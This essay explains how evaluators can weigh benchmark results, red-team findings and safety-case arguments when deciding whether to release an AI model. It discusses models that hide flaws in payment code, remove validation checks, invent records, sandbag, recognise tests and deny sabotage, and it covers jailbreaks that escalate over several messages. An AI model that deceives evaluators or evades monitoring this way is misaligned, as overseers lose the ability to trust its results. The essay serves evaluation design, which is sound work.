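If a 1% failure rate is too high and 0.5% is acceptable, a run of 457 prompts with no failures is about ten times as probable at 0.5% as at 1%. If the comparison were instead between a model that never fails and one that fails 1% of the time, 230 prompts would be enough for the same ratio. Many public benchmarks are large enough for this, including AdvBench, a popular set of 520 harmful requests.

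The same 520 prompts are nearly useless for rarer harms. If 0.1% is too high and 0.05% is acceptable, a clean run has a ratio of only 1.3. Kaur also considers a developer who can run 100,000 prompts. Even then, a clean run can't reach a ratio of 2 if the unacceptable rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular danger, such as help with biological weapons, is that rare, because nobody has good figures.

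If "evidence" means a clean benchmark, then for harms below the limit the evidence-only rule would reject every model, safe or unsafe, so it couldn't help anyone choose between them. Kaur recommends that developers state openly that clean results can't certify such a category, and say what other evidence they are relying on.

Kaur is more positive about benchmarks for common harms. In one example with 520 prompts, a model with a 1% harm rate would produce about five harmful responses on average, and one with a 0.5% rate would produce between two and three. Exactly one harmful response is therefore evidence for the lower rate, because that result is about 6.8 times as likely at 0.5% as at 1%. A run with no harmful responses is about 13.7 times as likely. An evaluator who treated one failure as proof that the rate was too high would be mistaken.

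For rare harms, a single failure is more informative than a run with no failures. With 520 prompts, the two results are equally informative when the unacceptable rate is about 1.3 in 1,000.

### What counts as a trial

These calculations assume that the trials are roughly independent and that the scoring rule stays fixed.

Benchmark prompts often aren't independent, because their writers produce many variations on a small number of templates. A model that handles one version safely will probably handle the others safely too. Statisticians make a rough correction by dividing the number of prompts by:

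**1 + (*m* − 1) × *r***

Here *m* is the number of prompts per template and *r* is the correlation between results from the same template. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The evaluator's 240 trials would then be worth about 71 independent ones, and she would need about 816 trials to get the equivalent of 240 independent ones.

Developers sometimes don't make clear what they counted. Kaur cites Anthropic's report on Claude 2, which says that the model gave a response worse than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 prompts. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, and for one of the four prompts about half of the responses were bad. Customers receive individual responses, so the share of bad responses matters to them, but nobody can calculate it from the published figures.

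The unit changes again when a person tries to provoke bad behaviour and adapts to what the model does. Someone who sends 100 messages, each based on the last reply, has run one trial. A second trial requires starting over, preferably with a different person.

The scoring rule determines what counts as a failure. A stricter judge who also counts borderline responses will record a higher failure rate for every model, which can make a rare harm common enough to measure. This is legitimate if the evaluator sets the rule before the test and recalculates both rates. If she loosens the rule afterwards, the ratio she calculated no longer applies to a clean result.

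### Better tests instead of more tests

A test that provokes more misbehaviour from unsafe models needs fewer trials. Suppose a skilled red team can draw harmful behaviour from 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the team draws none from a new model, that result is nine times as probable for an acceptable model as for an unsafe one (90% against 10%). In Kaur's comparison of rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, about 4,400 clean benchmark prompts would provide as much evidence.

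These figures are illustrative, and a high success rate on unsafe models isn't sufficient. If the red team also succeeded with 90% of acceptable models, its failure would have a ratio of 1. The evaluator therefore needs to try the method on models known to be unsafe and others known to be acceptable. Model organisms that hide flaws in code could provide the success rate on unsafe models. Kaur finds that developers often build reference models of this kind but almost never report how often their tests catch them.

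AI agents can do some of this work. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes auditor agents that change a task, watch how the model responds and adapt their next attempt. These agents have found models removing validation checks that blocked their progress, and making up replacement records without telling the user. If such a method raised an unsafe model's rate of misbehaviour from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, and safe models still never misbehaved, the evaluator would need 240 clean trials instead of 24,100. But each trial would have to be a complete, fresh attempt, and the auditor would have to provoke the kind of sabotage that worries the evaluator.

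### Lower bounds and upper bounds on capability

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that a model's success on a test sets a lower bound on its capability, but a failure doesn't set an upper bound. Nobody has a principled way to tell when testers have elicited a model's best performance.

Their example is the hacking test from Meta, on which other researchers raised a model's score from 5% to 71% on its first attempt with better software alone, and to 100% by also allowing repeated attempts.

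Barnett and Thiergart think this, like the assumptions in *Declare and Justify*, matters less when the danger is human misuse, because testers then only have to be better than the attackers at drawing out the model's abilities.

Newer work supports most of the argument. Kaur separates how often a model does something from whether any method could make the model do it. On the second question, one reproduced success is strong evidence, but a clean benchmark result has a likelihood ratio close to 1, however large the benchmark is. Barnett and Thiergart go too far, though, if they mean that a failed attempt can never be strong evidence. A red team that succeeds with nine in ten models known to have an ability, and then fails with a new one, gives the evaluator good reason to think the new model lacks it. This evidence weakens as people invent better methods, so the result needs a date.

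Developers still rely on upper bounds when deciding whether to release a model. In November 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5.2 hadn't crossed its second threshold for biological risk. Mowshowitz (thezvi) reports in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the evidence included trials in which expert teams worked on difficult biology problems with the model's help. No team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. But the teams also had operational trouble that may have come from the product and its tools rather than from a limit on the model's ability. The low scores are therefore good evidence of what experts could do with that version of the product, but weaker evidence of what they could do with better tools. Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but complains that Anthropic didn't make clear what score would have changed it.

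Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* describes a test of whether the model could choose the best moments to take harmful actions. Anthropic itself had limited confidence in the result because it had drawn out so little of the model's ability, and it had no other test to use.

The evaluator doesn't need an upper bound on capability, because she has already accepted that her model could sabotage its work. Barnett and Thiergart are just as doubtful about testing what a model tends to do. They think a honeypot, a test in which a model could apparently do harm unnoticed, can expose a misaligned model but can never give robust evidence that a model is aligned. The calculation with 240 trials gives a more favourable result only because it assumes that an unsafe model misbehaves as often in tests as elsewhere.

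### Tests unlike real use

That assumption can fail even if the model does not detect the test. Suppose it hides flaws in 5% of payment software tasks and in no others. Payment software makes up 10% of the customers' work, so they would get a hidden flaw in 1 task in 200, five times the tolerated rate. But if only 1% of the test tasks involve payments, the rate in the tests is 1 in 2,000. The model would then pass 240 trials 89% of the time, compared with 30% if the test tasks matched the customers' work. If the test included no payment tasks, the model would pass however many trials she ran.

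Kaur compared the prompts in two benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real questions from a public collection of chats. On a scale where a higher score means more similar text, the benchmark prompts scored about 0.18 against one another and about 0.06 against the real questions. A second way of representing the text gave almost the same result. An evaluator would therefore learn little about sabotage in everyday programming from a clean score on either benchmark. The difference from ordinary use isn't a flaw in the benchmarks, since they were meant to resemble attacks, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

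Tests can also be too short. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026) admits that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it" and recommends ways to improve the company's own tests and other developers'. One of its main criticisms is of tests that send the model a single prompt. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports that people get harmful information out of a model by escalating gradually, so a model that handles the first message well may respond badly by the fifth.

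In *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Kumari describes an example from Anthropic's research. A user plans a romance scam but presents it as helping a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question may look harmless on its own, and the user's intention becomes clear only over the whole conversation. Anthropic therefore has one AI model play the user and respond to whatever the tested model says. The tested model fails if it responds inappropriately at any point.

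More single-prompt tests wouldn't make up for a lack of multi-message tests. Suppose a model never goes wrong on the first message but does so 2% of the time on the fifth. It would pass 10,000 single-prompt tests, and the rule of three would put its failure rate below 0.03%. A set of 240 five-message conversations would have a more than 99% chance of catching at least one failure.

A test can measure the wrong thing. Anthropic points out that a model could do well on a test that counts refusals by refusing every question about suicide, even though it would fail a person in crisis. The evaluator could make a similar mistake if she counts only hidden flaws, because a model that abandons every difficult task will hide very few. She should count unfinished tasks separately, or she may reward the model for giving up.

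Realistic tests can also be dangerous to run. After incidents of its own, Anthropic temporarily stopped many evaluations that give models internet access. The pause makes accidents less likely, but the remaining tests are less like the work of customers whose models have that access.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. This is called evaluation awareness, and it is a particular problem because a model intent on sabotage has an obvious reason to behave well during a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation of its safety case that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic had found its models sometimes recognised a test and changed their behaviour. The company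 was trying to make its tests more realistic, but it acknowledged that its methods for measuring the problem were imperfect.

Models can also behave worse in tests than in real use. OpenAI found that models with high rates of "metagaming" (roughly, reasoning about the test itself instead of just doing the task) respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Its experiments suggest that this is partly because of what the model thinks the test is measuring. For example, a model might try to get around a warning if it thinks the warning is part of a puzzle, although it would obey the same warning in a customer's system.

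If the evaluator's tests had this effect, she would sometimes reject models that were safe in use. OpenAI also found that models with better test results still tended to do better in real use, so the test was useful for comparing models. But she needs an actual rate for one model, which a ranking doesn't provide. OpenAI's post gives no figures for the size of the gap.

Tests built from real customers' tasks are harder for a model to recognize because they contain fewer artificial clues. OpenAI replays recorded work and has a separate model imitate the responses of the software tools. Inconsistencies in those responses can still reveal the test, and newer models are better at detecting them, so a model may recognize a test that the previous version did not.

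Sandbagging, in which a model underperforms on purpose, can also distort results. According to Kumari, Anthropic's report considers that a model might do this to improve its chances of release or reduce the monitoring it faces. A low score on a test of dangerous skills would then be a reason for suspicion as well as reassurance. Developers can sometimes bring out a hidden skill by training the model on examples of the task. Barnett and Thiergart accept that this might work for known hacking techniques, but point out that nobody has examples of a technique that humans haven't discovered.

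Developers also look for signs of underperformance in test records. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic had a model check a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from tests of dangerous capabilities. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic thought the model was unlikely to underperform deliberately without mentioning it in its reasoning. That is plausible for a model that reasons openly, but the assumption also has to hold for a model with something to hide. Lie detectors have had trouble with models trained to lie, so they can't yet replace this assumption.

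Underperformance could undermine the evaluator's scoring rule, which relies on the same model to review its code in a fresh session. The model could hide flaws in the code by leaving them out of its review. Planting flaws might not expose this, because the model could recognise the planted ones and report only those. The evaluator should therefore also have human reviewers and a different developer's model check a sample of the code.

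### The limit on clean results

The evaluator can include this possibility in her calculation. Suppose 20% of unsafe models behave well whenever anyone tests them, and the other 80% misbehave in 1% of trials as before. An unsafe model then passes *n* trials with probability:

**0.2 + 0.8 × 0.99ⁿ**

As *n* grows, the second part shrinks to nothing, but the 0.2 remains. The ratio therefore can't go above 1/0.2, or 5:

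| Clean trials | Ratio if every unsafe model misbehaves in 1% of trials | Ratio if 20% of unsafe models always behave well in tests |
|---|---|---|
| 240 | 11.2 | 3.7 |
| 500 | 152 | 4.9 |
| 1,000 | about 23,000 | 5.0 |

Her odds that the model is safe start at 9 to 1 and rise to only about 33 to 1 after 240 clean trials. Even a million clean trials would raise them to only 45 to 1, well short of the 100 to 1 she needs, because 20 of every 1,000 models are unsafe but would pass every test she could run.

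Her results can't show whether 20% is the right figure, because these models' records look just like those of safe ones. Given these costs and this prior, an evaluator who follows the evidence-only rule and accepts 240 clean trials as sufficient is in effect assuming that hardly any unsafe models can recognise her tests.

She could release the model on test results alone only if the share were below 9%. At 5%, 316 clean trials would be enough. After a few hundred trials, she would therefore do better to spend her remaining time making the tests harder to recognise than running thousands more of the same kind.

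The small monitored trial could help because the model would do real work for real customers. If a model that behaves well only in tests can't distinguish the trial from an ordinary release, it should behave the same way in both. But if it can detect that reviewers are checking every action, it may behave as it does in tests.

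## Combining the evidence and recording the decision

The evaluator now has 1,000 clean test tasks, the engineers' statement about their transcripts, and a denial from a model with confession training. None of these justifies release on its own, so she has to judge how strongly they support it together. Safety engineers face a similar problem when they judge a whole safety case, and they disagree about whether to express the result as a number.

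### How confidence shrinks along an argument

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to calculate confidence in one small part of a safety case about cyber misuse. This part is the claim that the developer would need at most seven days to detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the AI system offline. Three smaller claims support it: monitoring detects the attack within a day, staff revise the safety case within five more days, and the developer shuts the system down within another day. Each smaller claim needs evidence and an assumption that the evidence is relevant (for example, that a shutdown drill resembles a real emergency), which makes six parts. The seventh is an assumption that no time passes between the steps.

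If all seven parts have to be true and they are independent, the confidence in the conclusion is the product of their probabilities. When every part has the same probability *p*, reaching 95% overall requires:

***p*⁷ = 0.95, so *p* ≈ 0.993**

Each part therefore needs about 99.3% confidence. If each had 95%, the conclusion would have only about 70%. An evaluator who wanted odds of 100 to 1 in favor of the conclusion would need about 99.86% confidence in each part. These parts make up a fragment of a much larger safety case.

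*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* points out that the same team and budget may be behind both the monitoring and the shutdown, so independence is doubtful. If parts tend to fail together, multiplying their probabilities understates the overall confidence. Two parts that each hold 90% of the time will both hold 81% of the time if they fail independently, but 90% if they always fail together. A developer who doesn't know how the parts are related can add up the doubts instead, since the total doubt can never exceed their sum. Seven doubts of 0.7% come to about 5%, so this method also requires about 99.3% confidence in each part. Barrett and colleagues describe this method as assuming independence too, but it doesn't need to.

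With both methods, every assumption that a developer writes down lowers the total. A careful safety case can therefore score worse than a careless one, which gives developers a reason to leave assumptions out.

Combining the evidence also requires estimates of the individual probabilities. Barrett and colleagues had AI models play a panel of experts and estimate how likely various objections to the safety case were to hold up. For the objection that a model might scheme and get around fine-tuning, ten runs gave an average of 19%, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The runs were close enough to make the estimate easy to reproduce, but they could all be wrong in the same way.

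### Answering objections before calculating

Barrett and colleagues used a method called Assurance 2.0. Its developers, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, ask for an "indefeasible" justification before they calculate any probability. A justification is indefeasible when people have looked for every credible objection and answered them thoroughly enough to be confident that no remaining objection could change the decision. This falls short of certainty because, as Rushby (2020) accepts in *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases*, full knowledge would require omniscience and well-justified belief is the best people can achieve.

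Suppose a reviewer objects that the evaluator's tests included no payment software. Under Assurance 2.0, her claim that the tests resemble customers' work is then unsupported, as is any conclusion that depends on it, even if she is 99.5% sure that the model is safe. She can answer by testing payment tasks or excluding payment work from the release. Smaller doubts can remain if their likelihood and worst consequences are small enough, but someone has to count them, because a hundred might be too many even if ten are acceptable.

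This standard is hard for AI to meet. Bloomfield and Rushby write mainly about systems such as aircraft controls, and hold that justified confidence requires near-complete understanding of how a system works. Nobody understands a frontier model that well. The evaluator also can't answer the objection that her model may recognise tests, so her argument for general release would fail before she calculated anything. A narrower claim might still pass, such as the claim that reviewers will catch harmful code in a small trial.

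For arguments that do pass, Bloomfield and Rushby use probabilities mainly to compare arguments or to find weak parts, and they wrote in 2024 that the absolute values "carry little significance." In August 2025 they stopped recommending the multiplication of probabilities and the addition of doubts for general use, because both calculations ignore *why* an argument has several parts. Their replacement, which Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) set out in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, uses different formulas for different kinds of support. With three claims at 90%, 85% and 80%, the results are:

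| How the three claims support the conclusion | Confidence in the conclusion |
|---|---|
| All must be true, and nobody knows how they are related | At least 55% |
| All must be true, and they are independent | 61% |
| Each covers a different third of the possible problems | 85% |
| Each supports the whole conclusion, but they share the same weaknesses | 90% |
| Each supports the whole conclusion, and their weaknesses are independent | 99.7% |

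A developer who publishes only an overall figure therefore leaves out something essential, because the same three inputs can produce almost any level of confidence above 55%. Bloomfield and Rushby also reworked the cyber example. Its three steps happen in sequence, and each estimate assumes that the earlier steps succeeded, so multiplying the three estimates is exact and doesn't require them to be independent.

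### Whether the numbers deserve trust

Other safety engineers doubt that such calculations should influence a release at all. *An investigation of proposed techniques for quantifying confidence in assurance arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2017) examined 12 proposed methods and showed that they could give implausible results. In one example, the safety of a system depended on a complete list of its hazards. Cutting confidence in the list from 99.9% to 0.01% lowered confidence in the system's safety only from about 90% to 86%. In another, 19 strong claims outweighed a very weak one that the argument also needed. Graydon and Holloway concluded that these methods need further validation before anyone recommends them as part of the basis for fielding a critical system.

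Bloomfield and Rushby reply that Assurance 2.0 would reject both arguments before calculating a probability. Even if someone calculated one, their formula would multiply by the confidence in the hazard list and give about 0.009% instead of 86%. This deals well with those examples, but Graydon and Holloway also complained that supporters of these methods usually rely on worked examples instead of controlled experiments or studies of past cases. More worked examples don't address that complaint.

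Many practitioners are also sceptical of numerical methods. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 of them, of whom 13 viewed these methods negatively and one positively. But avoiding numbers can cause misunderstandings. Bloomfield and Rushby mention that before the Bay of Pigs invasion, decision-makers interpreted "fair chance" in different ways.

Each position keeps part of both rules. Barrett and colleagues treat confidence as a matter of degree, as credence-weighting does, but want evidence beneath every part of the argument. Under Assurance 2.0, as under the evidence-only rule, one serious unanswered objection is enough to stop an argument, whatever its probability. The evaluator then uses probabilities to compare the arguments that remain. Graydon and Holloway also want evidence for the calculation itself, but they don't rule out a method that has been properly tested. The evaluator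 can reasonably use her odds to see which assumptions matter most, but she shouldn't give much weight to the difference between 99 to 1 and 101 to 1.

### Multiplying the denial and the tests

Her odds of safety start at 9 to 1. The trained model's denial has a likelihood ratio of about 2.7, and the clean tests have one of 5. If the two are independent, the combined ratio is 13.5, and the odds rise to about 122 to 1, above the 100 to 1 she needs for general release.

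Independence would mean that the unsafe models that pass her tests are no more likely to deny sabotage than other unsafe models. This is hard to believe, because a model that behaves well in tests to avoid detection has the same reason to lie when someone asks. Suppose every one of them would deny it. Among 1,000 models, the two assumptions give:

| Models remaining | Safe | Unsafe | Odds of safety |
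|---|---|---|---|
| Before any evidence | 900 | 100 | 9 to 1 |
| After passing the tests | 900 | 20 | 45 to 1 |
| After also denying sabotage, if the evidence is independent | 866 | 7.1 | 122 to 1 |
| After also denying sabotage, if all 20 deny it | 866 | 20 | 43 to 1 |

In the last row the combined ratio is only about 4.8, so the claim fails. The denial slightly lowers the odds, from 45 to 43, because about 34 of the safe models falsely admit sabotage, while none of the remaining unsafe models admit it.

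The truth is probably somewhere between the last two rows, but the model passes only if fewer than about 43% of the 20 would deny sabotage, and the independent calculation already assumes 35.5%. Her case for release therefore assumes that models that hide from tests are at most slightly more likely to lie than other unsafe models, and she has no evidence for this.

Dependence has the opposite effect here from its effect in the cyber example. When a conclusion needs every part to hold, parts that fail together make multiplication too pessimistic. When several pieces of evidence support the same claim, weaknesses that they share make it too optimistic. To avoid the error, she should estimate the second ratio only for models that have already passed the first check:

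**combined ratio = ratio for the tests × ratio for a denial among models that passed the tests**

If all 20 would deny sabotage, the second ratio is 0.962 / 1, or about 0.96, and 5 × 0.96 is about 4.8.

Bloomfield and Rushby give similar advice. Once a system has passed many tests, another pass is no surprise, so they recommend looking for a different kind of evidence that would be surprising if the claim were false. The evaluator would learn more from records of real work that the model had no reason to think anyone would read than from another thousand test tasks.

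The engineers' statement about their 1,000 transcripts has a ratio of about 2, so it would raise the odds from 43 to 1 to about 85 to 1, which is still too low. That ratio assumes a 70% chance that the engineers would notice sabotage. The chance may be lower, because the unsafe models not yet ruled out are good at hiding it. If the chance were 30%, and the company would still withhold the statement 70% of the time after noticing, the ratio would be about 1.3 and the odds about 55 to 1.

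### When the prior makes the decision

All of these results start from a 10% prior probability that the model is unsafe. The next table keeps the ratios fixed and changes only that prior:

| Prior probability of danger | Untrained model's denial alone (1.04) | Trained denial and tests, if all test-evaders deny (4.8) | Trained denial and tests, if independent (13.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 to 1 | 19 to 1 | 54 to 1 |
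| 10% | 9 to 1 | 43 to 1 | 122 to 1 |
| 5% | 20 to 1 | 91 to 1 | 257 to 1 |
| 1% | 103 to 1 | 476 to 1 | about 1,340 to 1 |

With a prior of 1%, the evaluator could release an untrained model after asking it one question and getting a denial. The odds would already be 99 to 1 in the model's favor before she asked, so she would be relying almost entirely on her prior, even if she believed she was relying on the answer. The denial changes her decision only if her prior is between about 0.99% and 1.03%. Below that range she would release the model without asking, and above it the denial isn't enough.

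An evaluator's prior of 1% may be correct, but she has to defend it as carefully as a test result. Aviation regulators depend on priors too. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that when software has run for *n* hours without failing, that record alone gives engineers an even chance of another *n*. If they were already 95% confident that the software had no critical faults, they can expect about 10*n* more hours without a critical failure. They have to justify that 95% with evidence a regulator can inspect about the software and how it was built, such as formal verification. An evaluator who starts at 1% because the developer has a good reputation has no comparable evidence.

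### Writing the decision down

A useful record lets someone who disagrees with the decision find the exact entry they dispute. The evaluator can begin by sorting the claims she relied on into those that someone independent has checked, those that someone has partly checked, and those that rest only on assertion. With invented findings, her list might be:

| Claim | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The model hid no flaws in 1,000 test tasks | Checked | Independent reviewers read the code, and others can repeat the review |
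| The developer will release the version she tested | Checked | The digital fingerprints of the files match |
| The test tasks resemble customers' work | Partly checked | She compared them with requests that the developer selected |
| Confession training makes unsafe models admit sabotage | Partly checked | It worked on other kinds of misbehaviour |
| Engineers found no hidden flaws in 1,000 transcripts | Merely asserted | Nobody outside the company has read the transcripts |
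| Only 20% of unsafe models behave well in every test | Merely asserted | She guessed |

The last row matters because an evaluator's own guesses are also unchecked claims, and this one limits what her tests can show.

Next, she should record the prior and the reason for it, the harm each kind of mistake would do, every likelihood ratio, and how the pieces of evidence may depend on one another. Where she doesn't know how strong a dependence is, she should give a range. Her combined likelihood ratio is between 4.8 and 13.5 under the two assumptions she considered, so the odds are between 43 and 122 to 1. She uses the lower figure because nobody has tested whether models that evade tests also lie about sabotage.

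She should also keep the objections people raised, including those she answered. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest keeping refuted objections in the safety case as commentary, because later reviewers may have the same doubts.

The record should then describe what would reverse the decision. In her case, better tests would reverse it if they cut the share of unsafe models that pass from 20% to below about 8.7%, because the odds would then exceed 100 to 1 even if every unsafe model that still passed denied sabotage. A prior below about 4.6% would also reverse it, provided she could justify the new figure without reusing evidence she has already counted.

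Every decision also needs an expiry date. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks because AI systems change constantly. They want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding and to withdraw it automatically when a key assumption no longer holds. They also recommend periodic reviews, with extra ones after major changes or serious incidents. The evaluator's claim covers six months, so her decision should last no longer than that. It should lapse sooner if the developer retrains the model, gives it new tools or switches off the monitoring, or if researchers find that similar models can recognise tests like hers.

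### Releasing the model to a few customers first

The decision doesn't have to be a simple yes or no. At 43 to 1, the model has about a 2.3% chance of being unsafe. With the costs she set earlier, the expected losses are:

| Decision | Expected loss if she approves | Expected loss if she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| General release | 22.6 | 9.8 |
| Small monitored trial | 0.9 | 4.9 |

She should therefore refuse general release and approve the trial. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a similar approach in aviation. When a new type of aircraft enters service, regulators need confidence only in the first few aircraft over the first few months. Experience with those aircraft then supports confidence in a larger fleet over a longer period.

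The comparison is imperfect because aircraft software doesn't behave better when someone is watching. To raise the odds from 43 to 1 to above 100 to 1, a clean trial needs a likelihood ratio of about 2.3. If safe models always complete the trial without trouble, the trial must expose at least 57% of the unsafe models that passed her earlier checks. She should estimate that share before the trial begins. If the share is too low because the monitoring is obvious, she should redesign the trial instead of extending it.

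### Signs of misuse

People misuse the evidence-only rule when they keep asking for more evidence without specifying what would be enough. They also misuse it when they apply it to only one side, for example by dismissing a warning as unproven while accepting an equally unproven assurance. A report of "no evidence of sabotage" is suspect without an explanation of how the tests would have detected sabotage. A long list of passed tests is also suspect if nobody has tried those tests on a model known to be unsafe. Refusing a cheap, reversible trial for lack of evidence is a bad sign too if the trial would supply that evidence.

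With credence-weighting, the clearest warning sign is a prior that is set or changed after the test results are in. Another is counting the same statement twice. Reviewers should compare drafts of the safety case, because a developer can raise the stated confidence by deleting an assumption instead of testing it. They should also be wary of odds just above the threshold when most inputs are guesses. They can then double the prior probability of danger, assume that the pieces of evidence share the same weaknesses, and check whether the model still passes.
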